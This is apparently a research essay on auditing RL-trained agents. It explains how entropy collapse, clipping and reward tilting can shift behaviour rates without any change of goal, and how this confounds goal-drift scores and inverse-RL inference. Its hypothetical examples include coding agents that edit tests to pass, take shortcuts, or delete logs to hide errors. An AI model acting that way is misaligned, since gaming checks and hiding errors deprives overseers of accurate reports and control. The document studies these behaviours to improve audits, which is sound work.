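In experiments by Park and colleagues, training on random rewards consistently lowered entropy in models from many families. Other researchers had already found that random rewards can improve benchmark scores, mainly in Qwen models. Park and colleagues attribute those improvements to the loss of entropy. They also found the clipping effects in mathematics training with real rewards, where adjusting the clipping limits was enough to prevent collapse.

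Jin and colleagues' runs fit this account. Entropy rose when they raised the upper clipping limit and collapsed when they lowered the lower one. Entropy also fell less when they made only one update per batch, in which case clipping has no effect because no probability has moved yet.

Random rewards show most clearly that a behaviour rate can change without any incentive. If clipping sharpened a coding agent whose rewards were unrelated to shortcuts, its shortcut rate would still move away from 50%, and an auditor would find no incentive for or against shortcuts in the reward function. Real clipping is unlikely to multiply all log-odds by exactly the same factor, but the direction of the change would be similar.

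### Does training amplify old behaviours or create new ones?

To interpret a reversal in behaviour, we need to know the behaviour's rate at an early checkpoint. If that checkpoint already took the shortcut in 10% of runs, training amplified an existing tendency, but if it never did, training may seem to have created something new. Researchers have similarly debated whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve occasionally.

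In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training, question by question. They counted a question as within a model's reach if at least one of many attempts was correct. For most mathematics questions they allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts. The table gives their counts for six of the trained models.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
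|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Chance affects both counts, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next. But if training had no effect, gains and losses should roughly balance. The imbalance for ProRL-1.5B-v2 is far too large to be chance, while chance could easily explain the 16 gains and 23 losses for Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B.

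On questions the model could still solve after training, its accuracy often improved greatly. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the starting model answered 12% correctly in one attempt and the ProRL model 96%. Given 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both solved all of them. On a leg-counting task, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

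Sharpening makes unlikely answers even rarer, including correct ones. It can therefore cause this kind of loss, and it can hide rare misbehaviour from an audit for the same reason.

Some gains do look new. On three kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model kept its lead over the starting model even at the largest number of attempts tested. The results also depend on the training method. Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit, using the same model and mathematics data. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of questions within reach on all six tests, while DAPO reduced it on four.

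Totals can hide these changes. In one comparison, a model solved 12 questions before training and 12 after, but only 10 questions were in both sets. On two mathematics tests, the number of solvable questions rose partway through training, then fell below its starting level. An audit of only the first and last checkpoints would miss a behaviour that appeared and disappeared between them.

Wu and colleagues also found that some trained models became less certain about individual tokens on average, even as their final answers became less varied. This limits how closely policy entropy and behaviour rates move together. The covariance formula applies to whichever set of actions the entropy is measured over, so the entropy of an agent's wording can rise while the entropy of its decisions falls.

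Researchers disagree about how general the limit is. ProRL argues that reinforcement learning can greatly expand a model's abilities in areas where the starting model had little training. Cui and colleagues accept that a ceiling exists when entropy runs out, but attribute it to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself. Park and colleagues take a similar view. In their experiments, using clipping to keep entropy higher increased the share of problems that a model solved at least once in several attempts.

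Part of the disagreement comes from the word "new". Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so almost any behaviour is possible before training. An experiment can only show that a behaviour was too rare to detect. If an early checkpoint takes a shortcut in none of 100 runs, its true shortcut rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With no shortcuts in 8,192 runs, the upper limit is about 0.04%.

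Rarity matters because training can only reinforce what the model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which policies and motivations the reward function evaluates. Similarly, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts which patterns of thought will spread based on how much the behaviour they cause leads to those patterns being reinforced, and how likely the patterns were to begin with.

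A general habit may have more chances to be rewarded than the answer to a particular question. A behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of attempts has less than a 1% chance of appearing in a group of 8 attempts at one prompt, but it would appear about 136 times across 17,000 prompts with 8 attempts each. A habit such as editing tests could earn reward on many of those prompts and carry over to the rest, whereas a solution that works on only one prompt can earn reward only there. A shortcut may therefore be able to spread from a lower starting rate than results on the limits of problem-solving suggest. This is an inference, because Wu and colleagues measured correct answers, not misbehaviour.

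## Can behaviour reveal whether the reward or the randomness changed?

Behaviour alone cannot fully separate a change in an agent's preferences from a change in how randomly it acts, because a stronger preference and a drop in randomness can produce exactly the same action frequencies. Collecting more runs would not help an auditor tell them apart in such cases. Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's objective from its actions, shows how much ambiguity remains and which extra assumptions would resolve it.

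The objective is usually a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inferring it from behaviour requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Even with a correct model, several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and an incorrect model can lead to the wrong reward function.

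### A stronger preference looks like less randomness

A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(a) ∝ exp(U(a) / τ)

U(a) is the utility of action a to the agent, and τ, a positive number, measures the agent's randomness. The formula is the softmax function with utilities in place of logits. τ covers all the randomness in the agent's behaviour, including any increase or decrease that training caused by changing the logits. It is therefore different from the sampling temperature T, which someone sets.

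The log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their utilities divided by τ. Multiplying every utility and τ by the same number therefore changes no probability. The coding agent's shortcut rate rose from 60% to 77%, which tripled its log-odds from 0.405 to 1.216. If τ was 1 at the early checkpoint, the shortcut's utility was 0.405 higher than that of an honest repair. Each row below then explains the late checkpoint's 77% equally well.

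| Explanation | Utility edge at the late checkpoint | τ at the late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger preference only | 1.216 | 1 |
| Some of each | 0.811 | 2/3 |
| Less randomness only | 0.405 | 1/3 |
| Weaker preference, much less randomness | 0.203 | 1/6 |

In the last row, the agent cares half as much about the shortcut as it used to, yet takes it more often.

Despite this ambiguity, an auditor can still infer how the agent ranks actions, because τ is positive and the action with the higher utility is therefore always more likely. The auditor can also compare the strength of preferences within a checkpoint, provided that the same τ applies to both choices. If the log-odds are 1.2 for one choice and 0.4 for another, the difference in utility is three times as large for the first. The auditor can't infer the absolute strength of a preference, and so can't compare it between checkpoints.

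Some randomness helps the auditor. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while Boltzmann noise also carries information about how far apart they are. Entropy collapse makes this information harder to recover from a limited number of runs. An agent with log-odds of 5 for an action takes it in 99.3% of runs, and one with log-odds of 10 takes it in 99.995%. The first agent has about an even chance of never deviating in 100 runs, and if it doesn't, the two look identical.

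### What stays ambiguous when the randomness is known

Even if the auditor knew τ, some reward functions would still be indistinguishable, because in a multi-step task an agent can earn the same total reward at different points.

For example, a coding agent can explain a bug and stop, or it can write a patch and then submit it. It discounts later rewards, so a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value. The table shows two reward functions it might have.

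| Step | Reward if submission pays | Reward if writing pays |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the bug and stop | 6 | 6 |
| Write a patch | 0 | 9 |
| Submit the patch | 10 | 0 |

If the agent is rewarded for submitting the patch, the patch route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it is rewarded for writing the patch, the route is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9. The patch route is worth 3 more than the explanation in both cases, so the agent behaves identically, and an auditor could not tell whether its goal is to get patches accepted or to write them.

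This kind of rearrangement is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ to each situation and changes the reward for moving from one situation to the next:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next) − Φ(current)

γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example. Φ is 10 once the patch exists and zero otherwise. The agent receives extra reward when it reaches a promising situation and loses that reward when it leaves.

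Skalse and Abate prove that, when τ is known, only one other ambiguity remains under the Boltzmann model. Behaviour doesn't show how reward is divided among the chance outcomes of an action. For example, if a flaky test passes half the time, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for running it behaves like an agent that gets 2 when it passes and 0 when it fails.

Neither ambiguity matters while the environment stays the same, because all the remaining reward functions rank all policies the same way. Their rankings can differ once something changes. If the coding agent became less patient and its discount factor fell to 0.5, the patch route would be worth 5 if the reward is for submitting the patch, so the agent would switch to explaining bugs. If the reward is for writing the patch, the route would still be worth 9. Repairing the flaky test so that it always passed would make running it worth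 2 to one agent and 1 to the other.

### What a wrong guess about the randomness does

Auditors rarely know τ and may guess it wrongly. Skalse and Abate show that, under the Boltzmann model, a wrong τ multiplies the inferred rewards by a common factor but leaves the ranking of policies correct. No other kind of error in the model preserves the full ranking.

This is good news for someone studying a single agent, but someone comparing two checkpoints needs to determine whether the reward or τ changed the common factor. An auditor who assumes that τ was 1 throughout will infer that the coding agent's preference for the shortcut tripled, even if training changed only τ, cutting it to a third.

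Randomness may also differ between situations, since training can reduce it more in coding choices than in e-mail choices. In that case, the inferred reward function still identifies the best policy if the agent takes its best action most often in every situation, but it may rank other policies wrongly.

The model is much less robust to errors about patience. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor, which sets how much the agent weighs later steps, is even slightly wrong, no behavioural model of the usual kind can guarantee a nearly correct reward function. The same holds for a wrong assumption about how actions affect the environment. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that typical errors are large. But they give the auditor another explanation to consider, because a change in patience can look like a change in goal, as when the coding agent switched from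 patches to explanations only because it had become less patient.

### Watching the agent in a second environment

Watching the agent under different conditions can reduce the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) analyses agents that maximise their discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices. The regularisation strength λ plays the role of τ, so a larger λ makes the agent more random.

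In one environment, they show that an observer can pick any values at all for the agent's situations and find exactly one reward function that fits both those values and the behaviour:

reward(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × average of v(next situation)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and v(s) is how much the agent expects to gain from that situation onwards. With 10 situations and 4 actions in each, the reward function contains 40 numbers. The probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers and leaves 10 free.

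A second environment supplies the missing equations, so the observer in the example would have 40 equations for 20 unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share a reward function but have different discount factors, or act in environments that respond differently to their actions, an observer can recover the reward function up to a constant added to every reward. This constant doesn't affect behaviour.

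The environments have to differ in the right way. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show how observers can check this by calculation if they know how each environment responds to each action. They also find that no number of observed agents is enough to identify the reward when part of the environment changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. In a simulated stock portfolio like the one Arike and colleagues used to test goal drift, market prices would be such a part if the agent's trades did not move them. An agent that liked high prices for their own sake could not act on this preference, so no observer could detect it.

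### What is left if the regularisation strength is unknown

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows λ. In their formula, multiplying λ and every v(s) by 3 multiplies every reward by 3 and leaves the behaviour unchanged in both environments. An observer who doesn't know λ can therefore use two environments to determine the shape of the reward function, but not its overall scale.

The theorem still suggests a useful test. An auditor could put the early checkpoint in two environments, for instance by changing which tools it has, and recover its rewards up to a constant and a scale. The auditor could then do the same for the late checkpoint and check whether the two sets of rewards are proportional. If they are, less randomness is enough to explain the change. If they aren't, something else has changed too, though the cause could still be uneven sharpening. This test is idealised, because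 the theorem assumes a short list of situations and exact probabilities, and a language model has far too many possible contexts to list.

The theorem also assumes that both observations come from the same reward function. If the reward function changes in an unknown way between them, the second observation no longer helps identify the rewards behind the first. The method therefore fails on data pooled from two checkpoints if the objective changed between them, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.

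An experimenter could learn more by adding a bonus of known size to one option, but would have to assume that the bonus's worth to the agent stayed the same. Suppose a bonus of 1 unit raises the agent's log-odds for that option by 2. Then τ is 0.5, measured in units of the bonus. If the same bonus later raises the log-odds by 6, τ appears to have fallen to a third of its earlier value. An agent that had come to value the bonus three times as much, with τ unchanged, would respond in the same way.

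### If the agent's rationality is also unknown

All these results assume that the agent is trying, with some noise, to get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes the agent's biases and mistakes. They show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function.

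The proof takes one line. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Applied to the coding agent that edits tests, the framework allows at least three readings:

- The agent wants nothing and follows fixed habits.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and does it perfectly.
- The agent wants the opposite of what it does, and always picks its worst option.

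Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to choose between these readings. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the reward function and the planner. All three readings need little more than a description of the behaviour, so their programs are close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also turns any sensible reading into its opposite, with a program of almost the same length.

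The reversal also works in the Boltzmann formula, where replacing U with −U and τ with −τ changes no probability. An agent that usually takes shortcuts could therefore be one that assigns them lower utility than the alternatives and has a negative τ. The model excludes this only by requiring τ to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions, and argue that nobody can deduce them from behaviour alone.

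One objection is that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and absurd divisions are possible there too, such as "laws" that list every event. The objection has some force, because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible reading of an agent is more complex than the absurd ones. If the sensible reading were the simplest way to generate the behaviour, a search for simplicity might find it. But the objection does not rule out the reversed reading, which is about as simple as the original.

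A more practical response is to add assumptions and test how well they work. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, start by assuming that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks. This still allows the reversed reading, so they add either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows its rewards on some of the tasks. They tested both versions on simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, and used a neural network to learn how each agent planned. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, even when the observer knew some of the rewards.

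Auditors of language models, unlike observers of people, can rerun the same weights at another sampling temperature, read the probabilities of individual tokens and ask for training records. This evidence makes absurd planners less plausible, but it does not remove the scale ambiguity. Sampling the late checkpoint at T = 3 would bring its shortcut rate back to 60% whether its preference had tripled or its randomness had fallen to a third.

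### The majority choice can flip under a fixed reward

Changing τ alone never changes the ranking of actions, but under exponential tilting, lowering β can reverse that ranking even if the reward stays fixed.

Tilting adds the difference in reward, divided by β, to the reference policy's log-odds. Suppose that before reinforcement learning the odds were 9 to 1 against a shortcut (a log-odds of −2.2), and that the shortcut earns a reward 1 higher than an honest repair. The rewards are the same throughout the table below.

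| β | Reward difference divided by β | Log-odds of the shortcut | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | −2.2 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7.8 | 99.96% |

The agent mostly repairs the bug at β = 1 and mostly takes the shortcut at β = 0.25. The majority choice flips at β ≈ 0.46. Sharpening would have pushed the 23% rate further down, so an auditor who tested only for sharpening might wrongly report a changed objective.

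The flip happens because β scales the reward's part of the log-odds but not the reference policy's part, which matters less as the reward's part grows. If the reference policy gave both options equal probability, β would act exactly like τ and could never reverse a choice. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies this special case with the standard form of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the reference policy is uniform.

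Even a small difference in reward can flip the majority choice if β is small enough. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows more generally that, as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the reference policy. In the example, a reward difference of only 0.1 would make the shortcut the majority choice once β fell below about 0.046.

Tilting also has a scale ambiguity, because behaviour depends only on the reward divided by β. A fall in β from 1 to 0.25 would explain the rise from 23% to 86%, but an increase in the reward difference from 1 to 4, with β fixed at 1, would explain it equally well.

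### Why every audit needs an anchor

The auditor has to look at another decision to tell these explanations apart. Suppose the agent also decides whether to add a comment to its code. The reference policy adds one half the time, and adding one earns 0.5 more reward than leaving it out. At β = 1, the agent adds a comment in 62% of runs.

If β fell to 0.25, the comment rate would rise to 88%, whereas if only the shortcut's reward grew, it would stay at 62%. The auditor can therefore tell these two changes apart, but only by assuming that the agent's preference for comments did not change. Without that assumption, a comment rate of 88% could also mean that both preferences had grown fourfold while β stayed the same.

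Such an assumption provides an anchor, a preference that the auditor takes to be the same at both checkpoints and measures the others against. The known rewards in Shah and colleagues' work serve much the same purpose, as would the experimenter's bonus. An auditor who simply compares raw rates is instead assuming that the randomness stayed the same, which is hard to defend after entropy has collapsed.

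The right anchor depends on what the auditor wants to measure. A choice between equally rewarded variable names can reveal sharpening, but it can't be used to measure β because tilting leaves that choice unchanged. To measure β, the auditor needs a choice that does affect the reward, such as the comment, and must assume that its reward stayed the same. An audit that has to rule out both explanations needs both kinds of anchor, which held-out probe tasks can supply.

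If training also changes the anchor, the auditor can miss a real change in the agent's preferences. Suppose β halved to 0.5, while training doubled the agent's preferences for comments and shortcuts but left its other preferences alone. The comment rate would be 88% and the shortcut rate 86%, the same as if β had fallen to 0.25 and nothing else had changed. The auditor would miss the stronger preference for shortcuts because the preference for comments, used as the anchor, had doubled too. Using several unrelated anchors makes this error less likely, since they would all have to move together to produce it. Statistical tests on token log-probabilities can show whether the anchors agree, but not whether they all moved together.

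### Does the cause matter if the rate is known?

One view is that auditors should measure how often an agent misbehaves on realistic tasks at the temperature used in deployment, without trying to determine its objective, because an agent that edits the tests in 86% of runs is equally troublesome to its users whatever the cause. In related work on reward learning, Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended application.

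Causes matter because they determine what happens when the application changes. Cao and colleagues trace this argument to the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that patterns in people's past decisions may not hold after a policy changes, because people adjust their decisions to the new rules. Predicting how they will adjust requires knowing what they want as well as what they did.

In the tilting example, suppose the agent encounters an untested task where it could delete a log file to hide an error. The reference odds are 99 to 1 against deletion, and at the early checkpoint, where β was 1, the reward for deleting the log was 1 higher than for keeping it. The auditor's original test gives the same 86% shortcut rate whether β fell to 0.25 or the reward for that particular shortcut grew. But the agent will now delete the log in about 36% of runs if β fell, and in about 3% if only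 the shortcut's reward grew.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a related limit for agents that choose the best action according to their beliefs about the world. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. Two different sets of beliefs can match all the observed data on treatments, blood pressure and outcomes, yet lead the AI to choose opposite treatments for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

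In that example the agent's goal is known, and only its beliefs are uncertain. A change in beliefs could therefore also explain a change in behaviour. A coding agent could start taking more shortcuts because it now expects that nobody will check, even though its preferences and randomness haven't changed.

Bellot and colleagues also show that an observer can still sometimes use past behaviour to prove that an agent will not choose a particular action in the new setting. This is more likely when the new conditions were already common in the observed data. The case for relying on rates is therefore strongest when deployment closely resembles the tests, and weakest when agents regularly encounter new tools and tasks.

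Auditors still need to test an agent even when they know the likely cause of a rise. Skalse and Abate's results on changed environments apply even when the observer has the right behavioural model and unlimited data, so a reward function inferred in one setting may give wrong predictions in another. Knowing the likely cause can help auditors decide which untested tasks to try first, such as the log deletion, where the competing explanations predict very different rates.

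## How can a goal-drift score move when the goal has not?

Many goal-drift audits reduce an agent's behaviour to one number, usually between 0 and 1. This number can change just because the agent has become less random, and whether it rises or falls depends partly on how researchers calculate it. The stock-portfolio test by Arike and colleagues, which other researchers have since reused, shows how such scores work.

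### The stock-trading test

The agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, makes it the portfolio manager of a fictional fund and sets a system goal, such as minimising emissions. Each step is one trading quarter, in which the agent receives a budget, reads growth forecasts, looks up emissions and trades stocks. Low-emission stocks grow more slowly than high-emission ones, so the agent can't use the same money to pursue both the system goal and the competing goal of profit.

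Four kinds of message put pressure on the agent: critical news articles, emailed complaints, distracting technical questions from colleagues and, once the agent has bought the wrong stocks, articles praising the new direction. None of the messages contains an instruction to change the goal.

The main score measures drift through actions:

drift = φ_b − φ_e if φ_e is less than φ_b, and 0 otherwise

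φ_e is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit the system goal when it is under pressure. φ_b is the same share in a baseline run without pressure. If the agent invests 80% in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.20. Arike and colleagues repeated each test with 20 random seeds, which varied details such as the messages, calculated a score for each pair of runs and then averaged the scores.

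With a prompt that simply stated the system goal, the four models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when that goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goals were reversed. A stronger prompt, with the system goal described as the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case. All the baseline runs used the stronger prompt, so the scores for the simpler prompt reflect both the pressure and the weaker wording.

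In a harder version, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal first and then return to its system goal. A second score, for drift through inaction, measured whether it failed to sell the stocks it had bought for the temporary goal. Arike and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through action in all 240 of its runs, but 0.72 for drift through inaction in the hardest setting. An auditor could therefore conclude that the same agent had kept to its goal perfectly or drifted badly, depending on which score they used.

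These results are now out of date. Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models because it was too simple. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a version with a more explicit prompt. Over 30 steps of pressure, the newer models' drift scores all stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini, a model from the original test, still drifted.

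The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the system goal. In a similar test with a temporary goal lasting 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

Menon and colleagues used a different score, which has no cut-off at zero and needs no baseline run:

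drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total budget

Here "aligned" is the amount invested at that step in stocks that suit the system goal, and "misaligned" is the amount in stocks that suit the competing goal. The score is 0 if all the money is in aligned stocks and 1 if it is all in misaligned stocks. An agent that drifts and then returns to its goal can score 0 again.

### From one run to two checkpoints

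Both studies measure drift within a run. An auditor who uses these scores to compare checkpoints has another problem, because training can change the agent's behaviour in the baseline run as well as under pressure.

The figures in the rest of this section are calculations for hypothetical agents, not experimental results. Suppose an agent puts its whole budget into one of two stocks each quarter. An early checkpoint chooses the aligned stock 80% of the time without pressure and 60% of the time under pressure. Training then only sharpens the policy, multiplying all its log-odds by k.

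| Checkpoint | Aligned, no pressure | Aligned, under pressure | Score against its own baseline | Score against the early baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Late, k = 2 | 94% | 69% | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Late, k = 5 | 99.9% | 88% | 0.12 | 0 |

With k = 2, the late checkpoint follows its system goal more often than the early one, both at baseline and under pressure. Its drift score still rises if the auditor uses the late checkpoint's own baseline, because sharpening improves the baseline more than it improves behaviour under pressure. With the early checkpoint's baseline, the score falls by almost half. Auditors should therefore publish the share of goal-following in each condition as well as the difference between the two.

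Training can also change how competently an agent pursues an unchanged goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming requests in a row and a constraint to follow throughout. In one setting without any pressure, a program that searched the code for violations found them increasingly often in two models' code, but a language model that looked for deliberate violations did not confirm them. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have failed to follow the constraint correctly. If so, a more capable checkpoint with the same goal would score better.

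Menon and colleagues similarly found that some agents named the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable stocks they already owned. When told in the prompt that existing investments counted as part of the budget, GPT-5-mini went from following the goal imperfectly to following it consistently.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) criticises aggregate drift scores for hiding which failure occurred. It separates commitment drift, where the intention is missing from later contexts, from binding drift, where the agent still has the intention but no longer connects the goal to the object it concerns. These failures need different repairs, and both can occur without training having given the model a new objective.

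The number of runs can also be misleading. In the version with a temporary goal, Arike and colleagues generated one opening sequence per model and continued it 20 times. This made the starting conditions more uniform, but a difference between two checkpoints tested this way could come from unrepresentative openings. An auditor could generate several openings from each checkpoint and have both checkpoints continue all of them.

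### Counting drift in one direction only

Arike and colleagues set negative differences to zero because drift towards the assigned goal is harmless or beneficial, and was uncommon in a test designed to push agents away from it. This makes sense for a warning signal, but it means noise alone produces a positive score.

Suppose pressure has no effect on an agent's average behaviour, but the share it invests in aligned stocks varies from run to run. The baseline share is then higher in about half the pairs and lower in the other half. The score keeps the positive differences and replaces the negative ones with zeros, so they no longer cancel out. If the differences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected score is

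σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

With a standard deviation of 0.10, the agent's average drift score is 0.040. If entropy collapse reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, the score falls to 0.008. Adherence appears to have improved fivefold, although pressure had no average effect at either checkpoint.

Running more seeds measures this bias more precisely but doesn't remove it. With 20 pairs, the expected score is about three standard errors above zero, whatever the size of the noise, so a routine significance test could give a false positive for drift. Averaging the differences before applying the cut-off would reduce the expected score from 0.040 to 0.009, and keeping the negative differences would reduce it to zero.

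The bias matters little when drift is large. With a true average difference of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the expected score is 0.201. The bias therefore can't explain the high scores of the 2024 models, but it could matter for newer models whose scores are close to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 runs did not have much of this noise, since symmetric noise would have made about half of its action scores positive.

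A score without a cut-off still changes with the agent's randomness. An agent that always invests in aligned stocks scores zero on Menon and colleagues' scale, so random mistakes can only raise its score. An agent that invests its whole budget at random, with equal chances for each kind of stock, scores 0.5 on average. In a two-way choice, sharpening therefore moves the score away from 0.5. Doubling the log-odds, for example, lowers a score of 0.10 to 0.012 and raises a score of 0.60 to 0.69.

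### Small deviations over many steps

Deviations compound over a long run, so the same sharpening affects different measures very differently. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of deviating from its goal at each step, independently of earlier steps. Doubling the log-odds of deviating cuts that chance to 1.2%.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with a deviation | 10% | 1.2% |
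| Runs of 30 steps with at least one deviation | 96% | 31% |
| Steps until half of all runs have a deviation | 7 | 57 |

An auditor who asks whether an agent ever deviates would report that deviation had fallen from nearly all cases to a minority. But the agent already preferred to follow its goal at every step, and now does so more consistently. If it had instead deviated at more than half of the steps, sharpening would have made it look less faithful.

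Pass marks can exaggerate small changes too. In one of Menon and colleagues' tests, agents had to adopt a new goal, and a run counted as a success if their average drift from the old goal over the last ten steps was above 0.8. Suppose an agent puts its whole budget into the wrong kind of stock at 20% of steps, again independently. It can make at most one mistake in those ten steps and still pass, so it passes in 38% of runs. Doubling the log-odds of the right choice cuts mistakes to 5.9% of steps and raises the pass rate to 89%. The pass mark probably caused little distortion in the actual test, because the models almost always followed one goal or the other throughout.

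Real agents' steps are not always independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. When they inserted mistakes into the earlier turns, models without a separate reasoning stage made more mistakes in later ones. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed stable, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

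The stock-trading test has two possible sources of this kind of feedback. The articles praising a new strategy appear only after the agent has drifted, and Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns of behaviour from earlier in their context. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of deviating at each step until it first deviates, and a 90% chance at each step after that. On average, it deviates at 64% of the steps in a 30-step run. If sharpening doubles the log-odds in both situations, the chances become 1.2% and 98.8%, and the average falls to 17%. The agent is more likely to persist once it has drifted, but it starts drifting much later.

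The effect also depends on how the risk of deviation varies between tasks. Suppose the agent never deviates on half of the tasks and has a 20% chance of deviating at each step on the rest. The average chance is still 10%, but only 50% of 30-step runs contain a deviation, compared with 96% when all tasks carry the same risk. Doubling the log-odds of deviation reduces the 50% only to 42%. An auditor therefore can't calculate the effect on whole runs from the average rate per step.

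Researchers have debated a similar problem in explaining why agents fail on long tasks. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Ord later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish such a decline, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve.

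Repeated runs of each task help separate the two explanations, but a model may also behave differently on the early steps of a long task than on the same steps of a short one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the opening steps that the short and long versions shared. An auditor should therefore test both checkpoints at the same length and not extrapolate from a 10-step test to a 30-step one.

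### Different outputs in one category

Drift scores count how often behaviour falls into categories such as "took a shortcut", but a model assigns probabilities to individual outputs. Sharpening keeps the outputs in the same order of probability, yet it can reverse the order of the categories.

Suppose a coding agent has one way of taking a shortcut, which it uses in 40% of runs, and six ways of making an honest repair, each used in 10%. Sharpening with k = 2 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the shortcut has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, and the six repairs have a combined weight of 6 × 0.1² = 0.06. The shortcut rate therefore rises from 40% to 73%, and the honest repair rate falls from 60% to 27%.

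An auditor would see the majority switch from honest repairs to shortcuts, even though the shortcut was always the most likely single output. If there were six kinds of shortcut and only one kind of repair, the same sharpening could make the agent appear to switch from shortcuts to honest repairs. The rule that sharpening favours whatever the agent does more than half the time therefore holds for a choice between two outputs, but not for a choice between categories that each may contain several outputs.

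The same thing can happen in the stock-trading test. Suppose the agent puts its whole budget into one stock each quarter, choosing each of three aligned stocks 20% of the time and one misaligned stock 40% of the time. With k = 2, it chooses the misaligned stock 57% of the time. Menon and colleagues' score would rise from 0.40 to 0.57, crossing the midpoint even though the agent ranks the stocks as before.

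Lowering the sampling temperature doesn't always reproduce this flip. Karan and Du (2025) explain why in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using an example of two-token outputs. One output has a weight of 0.40, and two others, which share a first token, have weights of 0.25 each. Squaring the weights of complete outputs favours the single output, by 0.160 to a combined 0.125. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the next token instead. The weights of the two outputs are then added before squaring, which favours their shared first token by 0.25 to 0.16.

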